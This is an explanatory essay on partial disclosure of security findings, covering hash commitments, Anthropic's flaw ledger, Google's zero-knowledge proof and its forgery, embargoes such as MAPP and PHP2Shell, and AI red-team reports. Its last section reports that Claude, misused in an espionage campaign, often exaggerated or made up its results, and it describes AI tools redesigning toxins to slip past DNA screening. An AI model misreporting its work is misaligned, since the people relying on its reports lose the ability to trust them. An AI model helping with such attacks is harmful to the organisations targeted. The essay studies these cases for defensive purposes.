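The random value stops people from guessing the document. Suppose the file contained only the sentence "The Model 40 lock opens without its key", and manufacturers sold 3,000 models. A burglar could write that sentence for every model, hash all 3,000 versions in under a second and see which code matches. If the file also contained a random 128-bit value, the burglar would have to try more than 10<sup>38</sup> values for each model. Blockchain Academy Mittweida's *Commit Reveal* uses the example of online rock, paper, scissors, where without a random value there would be only three codes to check.

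Anthropic used commitments in April 2026, when it announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software flaws. More than 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched, so Anthropic could describe very few of them. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) published 15 SHA-3 codes for withheld reports and exploits. They promised to replace each code with the document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the people affected. The list doesn't include reporting dates, so readers can't tell from it when each document is due. They acknowledge in a footnote that the files "could be empty", since the codes prove nothing about what the files contain.

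Carlini and colleagues mention no random value, and Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) doesn't list one among the items the company hashes for its larger public ledger of flaws. Nobody is likely to guess a full technical report word for word, but anyone who obtained a leaked copy could use its hash to confirm that it was genuine. Hashing the report together with a random value, stored separately, would prevent that.

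### What Anthropic's ledger shows

A finder can mislead readers by making many commitments and opening only the flattering ones. For example, anyone can appear to predict ten coin tosses by publishing a separate hash of each of the 1,024 possible results beforehand, then opening only the correct one. The defence is to keep every hash public and explain any that stay unopened.

Anthropic's ledger largely follows this rule. It had 7,349 entries on 2 November 2026, and the company says it never removes a code. At first, an entry shows only the code and a date. Anthropic adds the severity once it has reported the flaw, and later adds the project's name and the type of flaw. If the company withdraws an entry before publishing the document behind it, the code stays on the list with a mark beside it, but readers never learn what the document said.

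Anthropic explains that the "date committed" comes from its own records and can be earlier than the day it computed the code or first listed it. The dates are therefore weaker evidence than they look, and a sceptical reader should rely on the earliest copy kept by someone outside Anthropic.

About three weeks after the ledger launched, Garrity checked whether Anthropic was opening its commitments on time (*Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*). Ten findings had already passed the 90-day deadline without being opened, and another 168 would reach it within a month. The ledger showed only 27 fixed flaws, although Anthropic had mentioned 88 published advisories. It also left out the one CVE that, according to Garrity, Anthropic had named when it announced the model. That CVE and dozens of others were on the dashboard by November.

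Garrity also found that several flaws appeared to have been patched before Anthropic reported them, perhaps because somebody else had found them first. A commitment can show that a finder had a document by a certain date, but not that they made the finding first.

### Review by trusted outsiders

Somebody has to read the withheld document to judge whether it is right. Everyone else must then trust the reviewer, as they did when Britain's NCSC called the December 2026 cryptographic discovery valid. How far they should trust a review depends on what the reviewers saw, whether they had the skill to find a mistake and whether they could report one without serious consequences for themselves.

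Carlini and colleagues reported an early review of this kind, in which security contractors hired by Anthropic examined 198 of the model's reports. Their severity ratings matched the model's exactly in 89% of cases and came within one level in 98%. Carlini and colleagues suggested that, if the rest were similar, the model had found over a thousand more critical flaws. But according to Garrity, Anthropic later acknowledged that the model had overestimated severity compared with outside assessments, so the first 198 reports were probably a poor guide to the thousands that nobody outside had read.

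By November, six outside firms had reviewed 6,376 findings and confirmed 6,009 of them, or 94.2%. These firms tried to reproduce each flaw, which is a much stronger check than reading a description. Still, the percentage needs some interpretation:

- It includes real flaws that somebody had already reported, and others that the software's developers are unlikely to fix because they pose little danger in practice.
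- It covers about a sixth of the 37,966 candidates, and Anthropic gives priority to those it thinks most serious.
- It says nothing about the 3,225 findings that Anthropic sent straight to developers without the same outside check. These make up 63% of all the findings it has reported.

Anthropic calls the number of patches a more reliable but slower measure. A developer who writes a patch has usually examined the flaw and has no reason to flatter the company that found it.

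The firms work for Anthropic, which doesn't make them wrong but gives readers a reason to ask about the terms. A finder who wants a review to persuade strangers should let the reviewers choose which findings to examine, publish what the reviewers did and did not see, and agree in advance that they may report a failure. Two reviewers examining the same finding should work separately rather than compare notes, because they are then less likely to miss the same error.

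### How a zero-knowledge proof works

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true while revealing nothing else, and it needs no trusted reviewer. The locksmith could give such a proof using a hotel corridor that runs in a loop, with one of the locked doors halfway round.

While a witness looks away, the locksmith enters the loop from the left or the right. The witness then calls out the side from which the locksmith must come back. The locksmith can always do this if he can open the door. An impostor who can't open the door will be on the wrong side about half the time. After 20 rounds, an impostor has less than one chance in a million of having passed them all, and the witness still doesn't know how to open the lock.

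This proves the locksmith can open that particular door, but it doesn't prove anything about other lock models or how many hotels use them. It also assumes there is no other way around the door. If the corridor has a service passage the witness doesn't know about, an impostor can use it to pass the test every time.

Computer versions replace the corridor with mathematics. The finder runs a program on the secret and produces a short file, the proof, which shows that the program ran and gave a certain result. Readers can check the proof in milliseconds even if the program took hours, according to *Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing* (2026). A proof system is called sound if no one can produce a valid proof of a false statement.

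### Why Google withheld its circuits

On 31 March 2026 Google announced that breaking elliptic-curve cryptography would take a much smaller quantum computer than people had thought. This cryptography protects web traffic, software updates and most cryptocurrencies, among other things. Google estimated that a machine with fewer than 500,000 qubits, the units in which a quantum computer stores information, could break a key in minutes. That is about a twentieth of the number in earlier estimates, but still far more than any existing machine has.

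Craig Gidney, who designed the improvement, had found it about a year earlier and meant to publish it in full, as he had done with similar work, but he met objections. Gidney thought it unlikely that a capable quantum computer would exist within a few years, but he put the chance above 10%. If one did arrive that soon, some companies would not yet have replaced their cryptography, and a published attack might help attackers more than defenders. As a compromise, Google and its co-authors decided to publish an estimate of the computing resources the attack needs and prove the estimate without releasing the circuits.

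Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) gave the official reasons for partial disclosure in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*. They withheld a detailed blueprint because they thought hostile groups might use it, but disclosed the resources an attack would need because people who overestimate them may put off preparing. They also argued that coordinated disclosure allows longer delays for flaws that are hard to fix, and that replacing a cryptocurrency's signatures is very hard. Google urged other research teams to follow its example.

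### What Google's proof covered

Babbush and colleagues gave a separate proof for each of two circuits. One needed fewer qubits and the other fewer operations. In each case, the program that produced the proof did four things:

1. It computed a hash of the secret circuit, which Google published as a commitment.
2. It used the circuit itself to generate 9,024 random-looking test inputs, so that Google could not pick easy ones.
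3. It simulated the circuit on an ordinary computer and checked that every answer was right.
4. It checked that the circuit stayed within the stated number of qubits and operations.

A circuit that gave wrong answers on more than 1% of inputs would pass all the tests with a probability of at most 0.99<sup>9,024</sup>, or about 2<sup>−130</sup>. The probability has to be this small because a cheat could make a trivial change to the circuit, get a new set of tests and try again in private. Although 500 tests would catch such a circuit more than 99% of the time, a cheat could get past them after about 150 tries on average. Getting past 9,024 tests would take about 2<sup>130</sup> tries, which no computer could manage.

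Babbush and colleagues claimed only that the circuit is right at least 99% of the time, which they say is enough for the attack. The tests don't show that it is always right. A circuit that failed on one input in 1,000 would pass them about once in 8,300 tries.

Symbolic Software's *Recommending Post-Quantum Native Design Under Epistemic Duress* points out that the proof covered only one calculation that the attack repeats, not the complete attack. That calculation accounts for most of the computation. Building the full attack from it uses well-established methods, but the proof would not have revealed a mistake in that step. The figure of 500,000 qubits also depends on hardware working as reliably at that scale as it does in today's small machines, which nobody has shown.

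Symbolic Software, a consultancy, also complained that readers could verify the statement Google had chosen but could not audit the work behind it for further improvements or for errors in the wider argument. It worried that less trustworthy groups would copy the method. Even so, it immediately began advising clients to design new systems with quantum-resistant cryptography, because starting too late could expose secrets permanently, which is worse than wasting some money by starting too early. At least one sceptical reader therefore acted on Google's warning, although a full paper would presumably have had the same effect.

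### The forged proof

On 17 April the security company Trail of Bits published a proof of a false claim, which Google's checking program accepted because of bugs that Keegan Ryan had found in it. The company claimed a circuit with fewer qubits than either of Google's, less than half as many operations in total, and none of the most resource-intensive operations, of which Google's circuits needed at least two million. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* explains that the company had made no quantum breakthrough.

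The mathematics of the proof system worked as intended. It proved that the checking program had run and accepted the circuit, but bugs in that program made it accept a circuit it should have rejected. A claim of zero resource-intensive operations might have made an expert suspicious, but the same bugs would have let a forger choose a more believable number. Nobody could have told the forgery from a real proof by examining the proof alone.

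Trail of Bits told Google before publishing. Babbush and colleagues released a corrected version on 15 April, two days before the forgery became public. The circuits were unchanged, and Google's scientific claim stood. The published hashes changed only because the team hashed the circuit files in a different form, and the old hashes could still be checked against the earlier version of the software. Anyone making a commitment should settle the exact file format at the start, so that readers don't have to wonder about such changes.

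Trail of Bits could find the bugs because Google had published the checking program with good instructions. If a finder kept the program secret too, readers would not know what the proof proved. Trail of Bits concludes that a zero-knowledge proof moves trust from scientific experts to programming languages, compilers and cryptographers. That can be an improvement, because many people can inspect the program without being able to reconstruct the secret from it, but it requires that someone actually inspect the program, preferably before the finding is announced.

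Google's proof has another weakness, which Babbush and colleagues call ironic. The proof itself relies on elliptic curves, so a quantum computer large enough to break them could forge it. It is therefore convincing only while nobody has such a computer.

### How long the secret lasted

About two months after Google's announcement, André Schrottenloher of the French research institute Inria published his own circuits in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (2026). He reported that they need about 1.5% more qubits than Google's but between 6.5% and 10% fewer of the most resource-intensive operations. He released the full design and code, following the field's usual practice of making results reproducible, and did not take up the arguments about secrecy.

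Gidney congratulated him the same day. In Gidney (2026), *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, he wrote that he had not expected the secret to last the year, because the team's own earlier papers had given away the main idea. He had enjoyed the experiment but now thought that "the benefits are negligible, and the costs are many", for three reasons that would apply even without those papers:

- Announcing a secret attracts attention to it. Quantum computing is a tiny field, and Gidney thought that wide publicity could multiply the number of people working on a problem by a hundred.
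- Knowing that a solution exists makes it easier to find. Gidney recalls the mathematician George Dantzig, who solved two open problems in statistics because he mistook them for homework.
- A proof tells criminals and governments whom to threaten for the answer. Gidney thought it would be idiotic to publish one if a capable quantum computer already existed and only the author knew the method.

The first two objections apply to any announcement that people believe, with or without a proof. Bostrom had described both dangers in general terms. A zero-knowledge proof probably makes both dangers worse, because it removes the doubt that might have stopped a rival from spending months on the problem. The risk of coercion depends on how few people know the secret and on whether anyone can use the secret yet.

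Good evidence supports the first objection. Google's paper led directly to a public contest in which more than 100 people and their AI agents tried to design more efficient circuits. Each circuit's score was its number of qubits multiplied by its average number of resource-intensive operations, so lower was better. *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 26 July the best entry's score was less than half that of Google's circuit. The contest task was slightly easier than a real attack, but a version adapted to the harder task still scored about a third lower than Google's. Justin Drake of the Ethereum Foundation co-authored Google's paper and helped organise the contest.

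Long and colleagues published everything. They argued that openness helps people judge the risk and replace their cryptography in time, and that their circuits are only part of an attack that nobody can yet carry out. Within four months of Google's announcement, the best public designs were better than those Google had withheld.

The contest also revealed a milder way to game a test like Google's. The contest, like Google's test, used 9,024 inputs that depended on the circuit, so entrants could make meaningless changes until they drew inputs on which their circuit happened to do well. This was the main change in 19 of the 400 accepted entries that Long and colleagues classified. Anyone who publishes a proof based on random tests should therefore say how much a cheat could gain by redrawing the tests many times.

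### How far the case generalises

Withholding the circuits could have delayed an attack only if they had stayed secret until somebody built a machine to run them. They were public within about two months, and the machine is probably years away, so the secrecy is unlikely to delay any attacker. It also seems to have done defenders little harm, since the estimates they needed for planning were public from the start.

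A finding might stay secret for longer if no earlier papers hint at it. The attack that IBM's designers discovered in 1974 remained secret for about 16 years, but nobody had announced that it existed, and no AI agents were looking for it. Google's secret lasted two months, and we can't tell how much the earlier papers and the publicity each shortened that time. Gidney thinks the publicity alone would have ended the secrecy soon, which is plausible but untested.

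Whether two months help depends on how long the fix takes. They are almost useless when users need years to replace their cryptography. For an ordinary software flaw, which most vendors fix within 90 days, they could cover much of the wait for a patch. Babbush and colleagues note that other researchers had already demonstrated zero-knowledge proofs of this kind on known software flaws. But a finder can usually convince a vendor more easily by sending it the exploit privately. A public proof is worth the trouble mainly when the vendor denies the problem, or when its customers have to act before a patch exists and want more than the finder's word.

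Gidney's conclusion is also limited because it concerns a case where no working quantum computer existed. Open publication was a fairly safe alternative because readers could not use the circuits. If readers had been able to use them, open publication would have helped attackers immediately, while a proof would have given defenders at least a short head start. Gidney's worry about coercion would also have been much more serious, and the finder might have done better to tell a few defenders and announce nothing until those defenders were ready.

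Many findings can't be shown by a zero-knowledge proof, because no program can check them. A computer can test a circuit or run an exploit in a simulation, but it can't establish that a virus spreads between ferrets or that an antitoxin fails. A zero-knowledge proof could show that a biologist's secret file contains certain data, but not that the data came from a real experiment. Another laboratory has to repeat the work to check that.

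## Sharing withheld details with defenders and releasing them later

A finder who withholds part of a finding still has to decide which defenders should get the full version now and when to release it to everyone else. These decisions affect each other because the longer the details stay secret, the more defenders will need them before release, and each of those defenders could leak them.

### Microsoft's early warnings

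Microsoft releases most of its patches on the second Tuesday of each month. Shortly beforehand, it tells selected security companies about the flaws through the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP), which it started in 2008. The companies receive technical details, indicators of compromise and sometimes proof-of-concept code, so their products can block attacks on customers who don't install the patch that day.

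Microsoft vets the applicants itself. They must sign a non-disclosure agreement, sell products or services that actively protect Microsoft's customers, write their own protections, and show that they can keep data secret. They must also declare any duty to report flaws to somebody else, because that determines how much notice they can get:

| Tier | Notice before the patches | Members |
|---|---|---|
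| Entry | 6 hours | Companies in countries that require them to report flaws. They get general information and no PoC code |
| Entry+ | 24 hours | Companies without such a duty |
| Advance Notification Service | 5 days | Experienced members that share threat data and protect customers effectively |
| Validate | By invitation | A few highly trusted members who test Microsoft's guidance |

Ten days after each release, members report how useful the information was. After 30 days, they report which flaws they built protections for and provide data on how those protections performed. Microsoft can suspend or expel members that don't meet these requirements, so it can remove companies that take the details without using them to protect anyone.

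The rules exclude companies that make penetration-testing tools, which are used to break into a client's network with permission, even though defenders use those tools too. They also exclude products that detect attacks without blocking them. A hospital benefits only if it buys from a member. National response teams can join a related programme that provides lists of malicious web addresses and of genuine Microsoft files, but not the early notice.

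Information that Microsoft shared with its partners through MAPP leaked in March 2012. Luigi Auriemma, an Italian researcher, had found a serious flaw in Windows' remote desktop feature, and Microsoft patched it on 13 March. Within days, attack code appeared on a Chinese website. Auriemma recognised data in it that he had written for his own report, and the program also contained what looked like Microsoft's internal case number. Both suggested that the attack used code Microsoft had shared with its partners. In May Microsoft expelled a Chinese member, Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, for breaking its non-disclosure agreement.

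A finder could plant such clues deliberately by giving each recipient a slightly different copy, though nobody had done so in that case. This identifies a leaker only if the leaked copy is found. If a recipient instead uses the details to write a new attack, the only sign may be that attacks start suspiciously early.

That happened in July 2025, when attackers began exploiting flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, a day before the first patch. FDD's *Microsoft Severs Chinese Access to Cybersecurity Vulnerability Information* (2025), a brief from a Washington think tank, reports that they compromised dozens of government agencies and companies. Microsoft investigated whether a MAPP member had leaked the details. The timing fits a leak but doesn't prove one, because a researcher had demonstrated the attack at a hacking contest in May and others could have found the flaws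 independently.

Microsoft tightened the rules anyway for members whose national laws require them to report flaws to the state, as Chinese law does, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025). Those members now get a general written description instead of proof-of-concept code, according to Paganini (2025), in *After SharePoint attacks, Microsoft stops sharing PoC exploit code with China*. Other members also seem to get less notice now. Notice was typically two weeks in 2025, according to a Register article excerpted in Slashdot's *Microsoft Reportedly Cuts China's Early Access to Bug Disclosures, PoC Exploit Code*, and the longest period Microsoft now lists is five days.

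Shorter notice can greatly reduce the risk of a leak. Suppose, with invented figures, that each of 100 member companies has a 1 in 5,000 chance of leaking on any given day. If they all hold the details for 14 days, the total is 1,400 member-days, and the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.9998<sup>1,400</sup>, or 24%. If ten trusted members get five days and the other 90 get one, the total is 140 member-days and the chance falls to 3%. But those 90 then have only one day to write and test their protections.

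### Access to data on AI-designed toxins

Companies that make DNA to order use screening software to detect requests for the genes of dangerous toxins or microbes. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues found in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025) that AI tools could redesign harmful proteins so that some of this software no longer reliably recognised them. The team worked entirely on computers. They privately told the software makers, who improved their products before the paper appeared in *Science* that October, though the improved versions still missed some designs.

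*Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* explains that this group of companies and researchers concentrated on screening because ordering DNA is the step where a computer design becomes a physical molecule. That makes it a good place to stop dangerous designs.

The researchers judged some of their data and code too hazardous to publish, so a separate non-profit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), handles requests for them. According to Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer and a co-author of the paper, applicants tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they want the material for, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request. The material is in tiers, from low-risk summaries through sensitive technical data to the software itself. Successful applicants sign an agreement with non-disclosure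 terms before they receive anything. The plan also allows for releasing material once the risk falls, and for another organisation to take over if IBBIS closes.

| | MAPP | Data on AI-designed toxins |
|---|---|---|
| Who vets applicants | Microsoft | IBBIS and an expert committee |
| What recipients owe | Working protections and two reports per release | A stated purpose and a signed agreement |
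| When everyone gets the details | Often soon after the patch | No fixed date |
| Likely first sign of a leak | Early attacks, or code that somebody recognises | Possibly none |

IBBIS has an advantage over Microsoft as a gatekeeper, because Microsoft sells security products that compete with those of MAPP members. The authors also settled who would vet applicants before they published, which nobody had managed for the bird flu papers in 2012. But a capable scientist without a recognised institution may struggle to show a legitimate need, and readers without access can't check the most sensitive results.

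The last row of the table is the most worrying because stolen biological data can sit on a computer for years without anyone noticing, whereas stolen attack code tends to show up on somebody's sensors. For the most hazardous tier, a custodian could run an applicant's test and return only the result, so that fewer copies exist.

### Project Zero's fixed dates

Google Project Zero avoids most of this vetting by giving its full reports to the vendor first and to everyone else later. When other companies affected by a flaw ask for an early copy, it declines by default, because it has seen such arrangements lead to leaks, delayed patches and inconsistent decisions about which companies to include.

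The publication date depends on whether and when the vendor fixes the flaw. Under the rules that still applied in late 2026, if a vendor releases a fix on day 40, the team publishes the details on day 70, which gives users 30 days to install it. A vendor that commits to releasing a fix within two weeks after the 90-day deadline may get an extension, but the details still come out by day 120, so a fix on day 100 leaves users only 20 days. If no fix is expected, the team publishes on day 90, or sooner if the vendor says it won't fix the flaw.

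For flaws that attackers are already using, the deadline is seven days. Keeping the details secret helps much less in these cases, since at least some attackers know them.

By July 2025 Project Zero had counted ten exceptions among 2,103 cases. Four concerned flaws in Samsung's Exynos modems that could let an attacker take over a phone through the internet. Project Zero announced those flaws in March 2023 but withheld the details past the usual date because it thought skilled attackers could quickly build a reliable exploit. In the meantime, it told phone owners which features to turn off, so they could protect themselves without knowing how the attack worked.

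Since July 2025, Project Zero has also published brief early notices that a flaw exists. They are meant for companies that build a vendor's code into their own products, such as phone makers that use a chip maker's driver. These companies can't plan for a fix they haven't heard about, but a notice lets them ask the vendor about it. Willis concedes that the notices may bring unwelcome attention to vendors without such customers, though these vendors account for a minority of the flaws the team reports.

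The security expert Bruce Schneier (2025), in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, liked the extra pressure on vendors but worried that notices without a severity rating could cause needless panic. He also pointed out that Google benefits when it reduces confidence in competitors' products.

### The SHA-1 collision

On 23 February 2017, researchers from Google and the Dutch institute CWI published two different PDF files with the same fingerprint under SHA-1, a cryptographic hash function. Nobody had done this before, and anyone could confirm it by running SHA-1 on both files. The team said it would wait 90 days before releasing the code that produced the files. It offered a free tool for detecting such files, which gave defenders some protection in the meantime.

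Ninety days is far too short to replace a hash function everywhere, but much of the work of replacing SHA-1 was already done. Google's Chrome browser, for example, had stopped accepting website certificates that relied on it. Git, the software most programmers use to track changes to their code, still used SHA-1. In May, shortly before the 90 days were up, Git adopted a version that detects this kind of attack.

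The published pair gave readers more than the team may have intended. Within days, other people had worked out how to make new pairs of matching PDFs from it, without the team's code. Anyone who publishes an example as proof should check what readers could do with it as well as what they could learn from it.

### Kaminsky's request for silence

Dan Kaminsky, an American researcher, tried to keep the details of a flaw secret after the patch had come out. He found the flaw in early 2008 in the domain name system, the directory that computers use to find the machine behind a web address. An attacker could plant false entries and, for instance, send a bank's customers to a thief's website. Kaminsky privately told the main makers of the software, and they spent months preparing to release a patch together.

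The patches came out on 8 July. Kaminsky announced what the flaw could do and put a test for it on his website, but withheld the attack method until a conference talk on 6 August. He asked other researchers not to speculate in public until then, to give network operators about 30 days to install the patches.

They had 13 days before the details came out. Some researchers had doubted that the flaw was new, so Kaminsky had explained it privately to a few of them, including Thomas Ptacek of the security company Matasano. On 21 July Thomas Dullien, a German researcher whom Kaminsky had not briefed, published a guess that was largely right. Matasano then mistakenly posted the full details on its blog. It quickly took the post down and apologised, but readers had already copied it. Attack code was public within about two days, and before the end of the month somebody had used the flaw against a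 server run by AT&T.

About 86% of the people who used Kaminsky's test in the first few days had vulnerable systems, compared with about 52% in late July. These people chose to take the test, so the figures may not hold for the internet as a whole. Still, they suggest that the 13 days helped and that the other 17 would have helped further.

Kaminsky's request could restrain only people willing to go along with it, and everyone else learned from it that there was a puzzle worth solving. Briefing the sceptics won their support, but it also gave the details to a company that had no patch to write.

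### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP is a programming language that runs about 70% of websites. In October 2026 the project was preparing to fix two flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, that could let a stranger run programs on a web server. Times below are in UTC:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2024 | A developer sees the first signs of one flaw, but work on a fix stalls |
| 11 August 2026 | The security firm Calif and OpenAI independently report the underlying fault |
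| 17 October | Amazon records an exploitation attempt |
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The flaws' CVE numbers begin to circulate online |
| 20 October, evening | Claimed exploits spread |
| 21 October, 07:41 | The software company Chainguard publishes fixed versions |
| 21 October, 13:40 | PHP releases its patches |

The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) calls the delay after 2024 a "structural failure". The security team worked by consensus and couldn't choose between several fixes, any of which might have broken other software. It also knew of no practical attack at the time. The fix became the team's top priority once Calif and OpenAI supplied a practical attack.

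Many companies needed advance notice because the project publishes source code that others turn into installable software. *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure* (Barnes, 2026) reports that distributors got the patch early, and that the team worked with firewall companies such as Cloudflare so they could have blocking rules ready before release day. MAPP provides much the same service. Nils Adermann, a board member of the PHP Foundation, said that close to 100 vendors were working under the embargo.

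*Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the leak began when a user of the forum Hacker News posted the two CVE numbers, said the flaws affected versions as old as PHP 5, and gave 22 October as the disclosure date. That is only the second level of detail. Calif then mistakenly published a video of its exploit working. The Foundation says the video revealed more about the flaws and sped up other people's attempts to write exploits, even after Calif deleted it.

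The PHP team brought the patch release forward by a day, to 14:00 on 21 October, and reserved the right to release the patches earlier if details became public or attackers began using the flaws. Greig (2026) reports in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* that the team couldn't release them immediately because distributors were still packaging them. The patches came out 20 minutes before the new time, according to the European cybersecurity agency, cited in EconoTimes' *PHP’s Emergency Fixes Highlight Reliance on Limited Security Staff* (2026).

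European and British authorities told organisations to get ready to patch immediately. The EU's response team, CERT-EU, suggested that owners take applications off the public internet if they couldn't patch them straight away. Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline that Wednesday. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes many site operators spending the day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the update and how to tell whether it had installed. Answering these basic questions publicly would not have helped attackers.

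#### The broken embargo

Chainguard had received the patch under the embargo and published it about six hours early. Its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, defended the decision in a post, and Adermann replied (Barnes, 2026, *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*). Lorenc said that several security vendors had confirmed exploits in the wild, that much was already public, and that anyone could download the fixed versions. Adermann answered that the vendors had seen only people probing and trying to exploit the flaws. He also said that Lorenc acted without contacting the PHP team, whereas Lorenc says he notified the disclosure group immediately.

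The Foundation's main complaint was that attackers could study Chainguard's fix while everyone else waited for theirs. Six hours is long enough for that to matter. In Anthropic's Firefox tests, Claude Mythos Preview turned a patch into its first working exploit in just under an hour. Barnes sides with the Foundation and argues that if probing were enough to end an embargo, no embargo could last, because somebody is always probing. That seems right about probing in general, but an attempt that uses the secret flaw itself suggests that the details have already leaked.

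Lorenc's account also suggests that announcing a flaw, even without details, can help others find it. On 16 October one of the original researchers told Chainguard that something was coming in PHP. Lorenc says the company found the same flaw that night, using its own tools and a leading AI model with a basic prompt. Google Project Zero's view that merely announcing a flaw in a large product doesn't help attackers predates such models. Chainguard is unusually skilled, and Lorenc had a reason to stress how easy the search was, but Project Zero should test its notices in the same way.

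#### What attackers managed to do

*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to 17 October. Several security companies saw attempts before the patches came out (Arghire, 2026, *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors*). These attempts may not have succeeded, and some of the early ones could have come from companies in the embargo testing their defences. The Foundation checked several exploits circulating before the release and found that none worked. Volker Dusch, who works on AI security for the Foundation, said that some of the exploits in screenshots on social media worked only against specially modified software.

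Mass activity began shortly after the patches. On 30 October, nine days after the release, Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*, judged that a wave of website hacks had been "largely averted". On 4 November, Ferreira (2026), in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, described a new exploit that "ravages servers". The two descriptions are hard to reconcile, and quiet break-ins may take months to discover.

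Greig cites an estimate by Cisco's security researchers that about half of vulnerable systems may never receive a patch, since many run versions that PHP no longer supports. On 19 November, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reported that PHP had fixed seven more critical flaws, one of them caused by an incomplete fix for PHP2Shell.

### A checklist before sharing

Whether to tell one more company depends on how many users it can protect and how likely it is to leak. Suppose a distributor serves 2% of users and early notice would spare them three days of exposure, an average of 0.06 days across all users. If the distributor has a 1% chance of leaking, and a leak would expose everyone for four extra days, telling it adds an expected 0.04 days of exposure per user. The benefit is larger, so the finder should tell it. A distributor with the same leak risk but only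 1% of users should wait, because telling it would spare an average of only 0.03 days. These figures are invented, but deciding from rough estimates is better than telling every company that asks.

The finder should settle five things before sending anything:

1. Who receives the details. Start with those who can write the fix, package it or block attacks. Name one person at each organisation, and decide who will judge later requests.
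2. What they agree to. Recipients should say what they will do with the material, who else will see it, and whether any law obliges them to pass it on. Give each of them a marked copy with only as much detail as their task needs, and say what happens to anyone who breaks the agreement.
3. When everyone gets the details. Choose a date that allows time to install the fix as well as write it. If there is no fix in sight, set a date to review the secrecy and name an organisation to hold the material until then. A hash commitment will let readers check that the finder later releases the same document.
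4. What brings the date forward. Likely triggers are a public leak of the method, a fixed version that appears early, a second finder who intends to publish, and attacks that use the flaw. Define an attack precisely enough that 100 companies would recognise the same one, and say who decides and how they will tell the others.
5. What to publish if the secret leaks. Have a statement ready that names the affected products and versions, explains how to check for them, gives the time of the fix and lists what users can do until then. Leave space for what the finder has confirmed about attacks, with attempts and successful break-ins listed separately.

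## Writing an AI red-team report

An AI red-team report usually contains two kinds of finding. Some are flaws in other people's products, such as a browser bug that a model found, and the finder can publish these on the usual timetable for disclosing software flaws. Others are about the model's own abilities. No vendor can patch these, but the model's developer can filter its answers or restrict who uses it.

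Four publications from 2025 and 2026 differ in how much they disclose. They cover a real spying campaign, a model that looks for software flaws, a simulated break-in and the speed of AI research.

### The espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes misuse by real attackers, but the company had to make the same choices about what to publish as a red team. Anthropic says a group sponsored by the Chinese state used its model Claude against roughly 30 organisations and got into "a handful" of them. It estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people approved the main steps. The report also discloses that Claude often exaggerated its results and sometimes made them up, which slowed the attackers down.

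The company named no victims and published no indicators of compromise. It said it was publishing the report to help industry, government and researchers strengthen their defences. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, replied that the report contained no actionable intelligence, according to CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. BleepingComputer asked for technical information and got no answer, according to a copy of its story in the AI Incident Database.

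Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that the company had given indicators to technology firms, research laboratories and others with which it has sharing agreements. He said it was "just not something that we wanted to share with the general public". His explanation covers who got the indicators but not what harm publishing them would have done.

Anthropic's choice has some merit. The company had notified affected organisations, and Beaumont himself said that existing products already detect the attackers' methods, so the indicators might have added little for most people. But an organisation that Anthropic had not notified had no way to check whether the same group had attacked it. Other criminals would have learned almost nothing from a list of addresses the attackers had stopped using.

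Jen Easterly, a former director of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, credited Anthropic for coming forward but wanted to know which tasks AI had actually sped up, how often people had to step in and how reliable the results were. Anthropic could have answered these questions with numbers. She also mentioned prompts and code samples, which are much closer to operational detail.

The 80 to 90% figure for the model's share of the work needs more explanation. Anthropic based it on the volume and pattern of requests but didn't define a unit of work. If a thousand quick scans count a thousand times as much as one difficult decision, the model's share will look enormous. Klein said that the hardest part was building the software that directed Claude, which people did, and that without Claude the campaign would have needed a team of about ten. That comparison is probably more useful to most readers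 than the percentage.

CyberScoop began its article by saying that the group had breached at least 30 organisations, but that was the number of targets. A report should give successes and attempts in the same sentence, because journalists often quote only one.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In their April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, Carlini and colleagues said it would be irresponsible to describe the unpatched flaws, which were nearly all of those the model had found. But they explained several exploits for patched flaws step by step. The model had written some of these exploits from public identifiers and patches alone, so an attacker with an equally good model would not have needed the explanation, though few attackers can have had such a model in April.

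Anthropic also limited access to the model itself, to roughly 50 organisations according to *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2026). *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) says that a main reason for the limited release was the model's skill at turning flaws into complete attacks.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objected that Anthropic had given no comparison with existing automated tools and no false-positive rates. She also thought that withholding the model served the company's "safety first" image while preventing independent experts from checking its claims.

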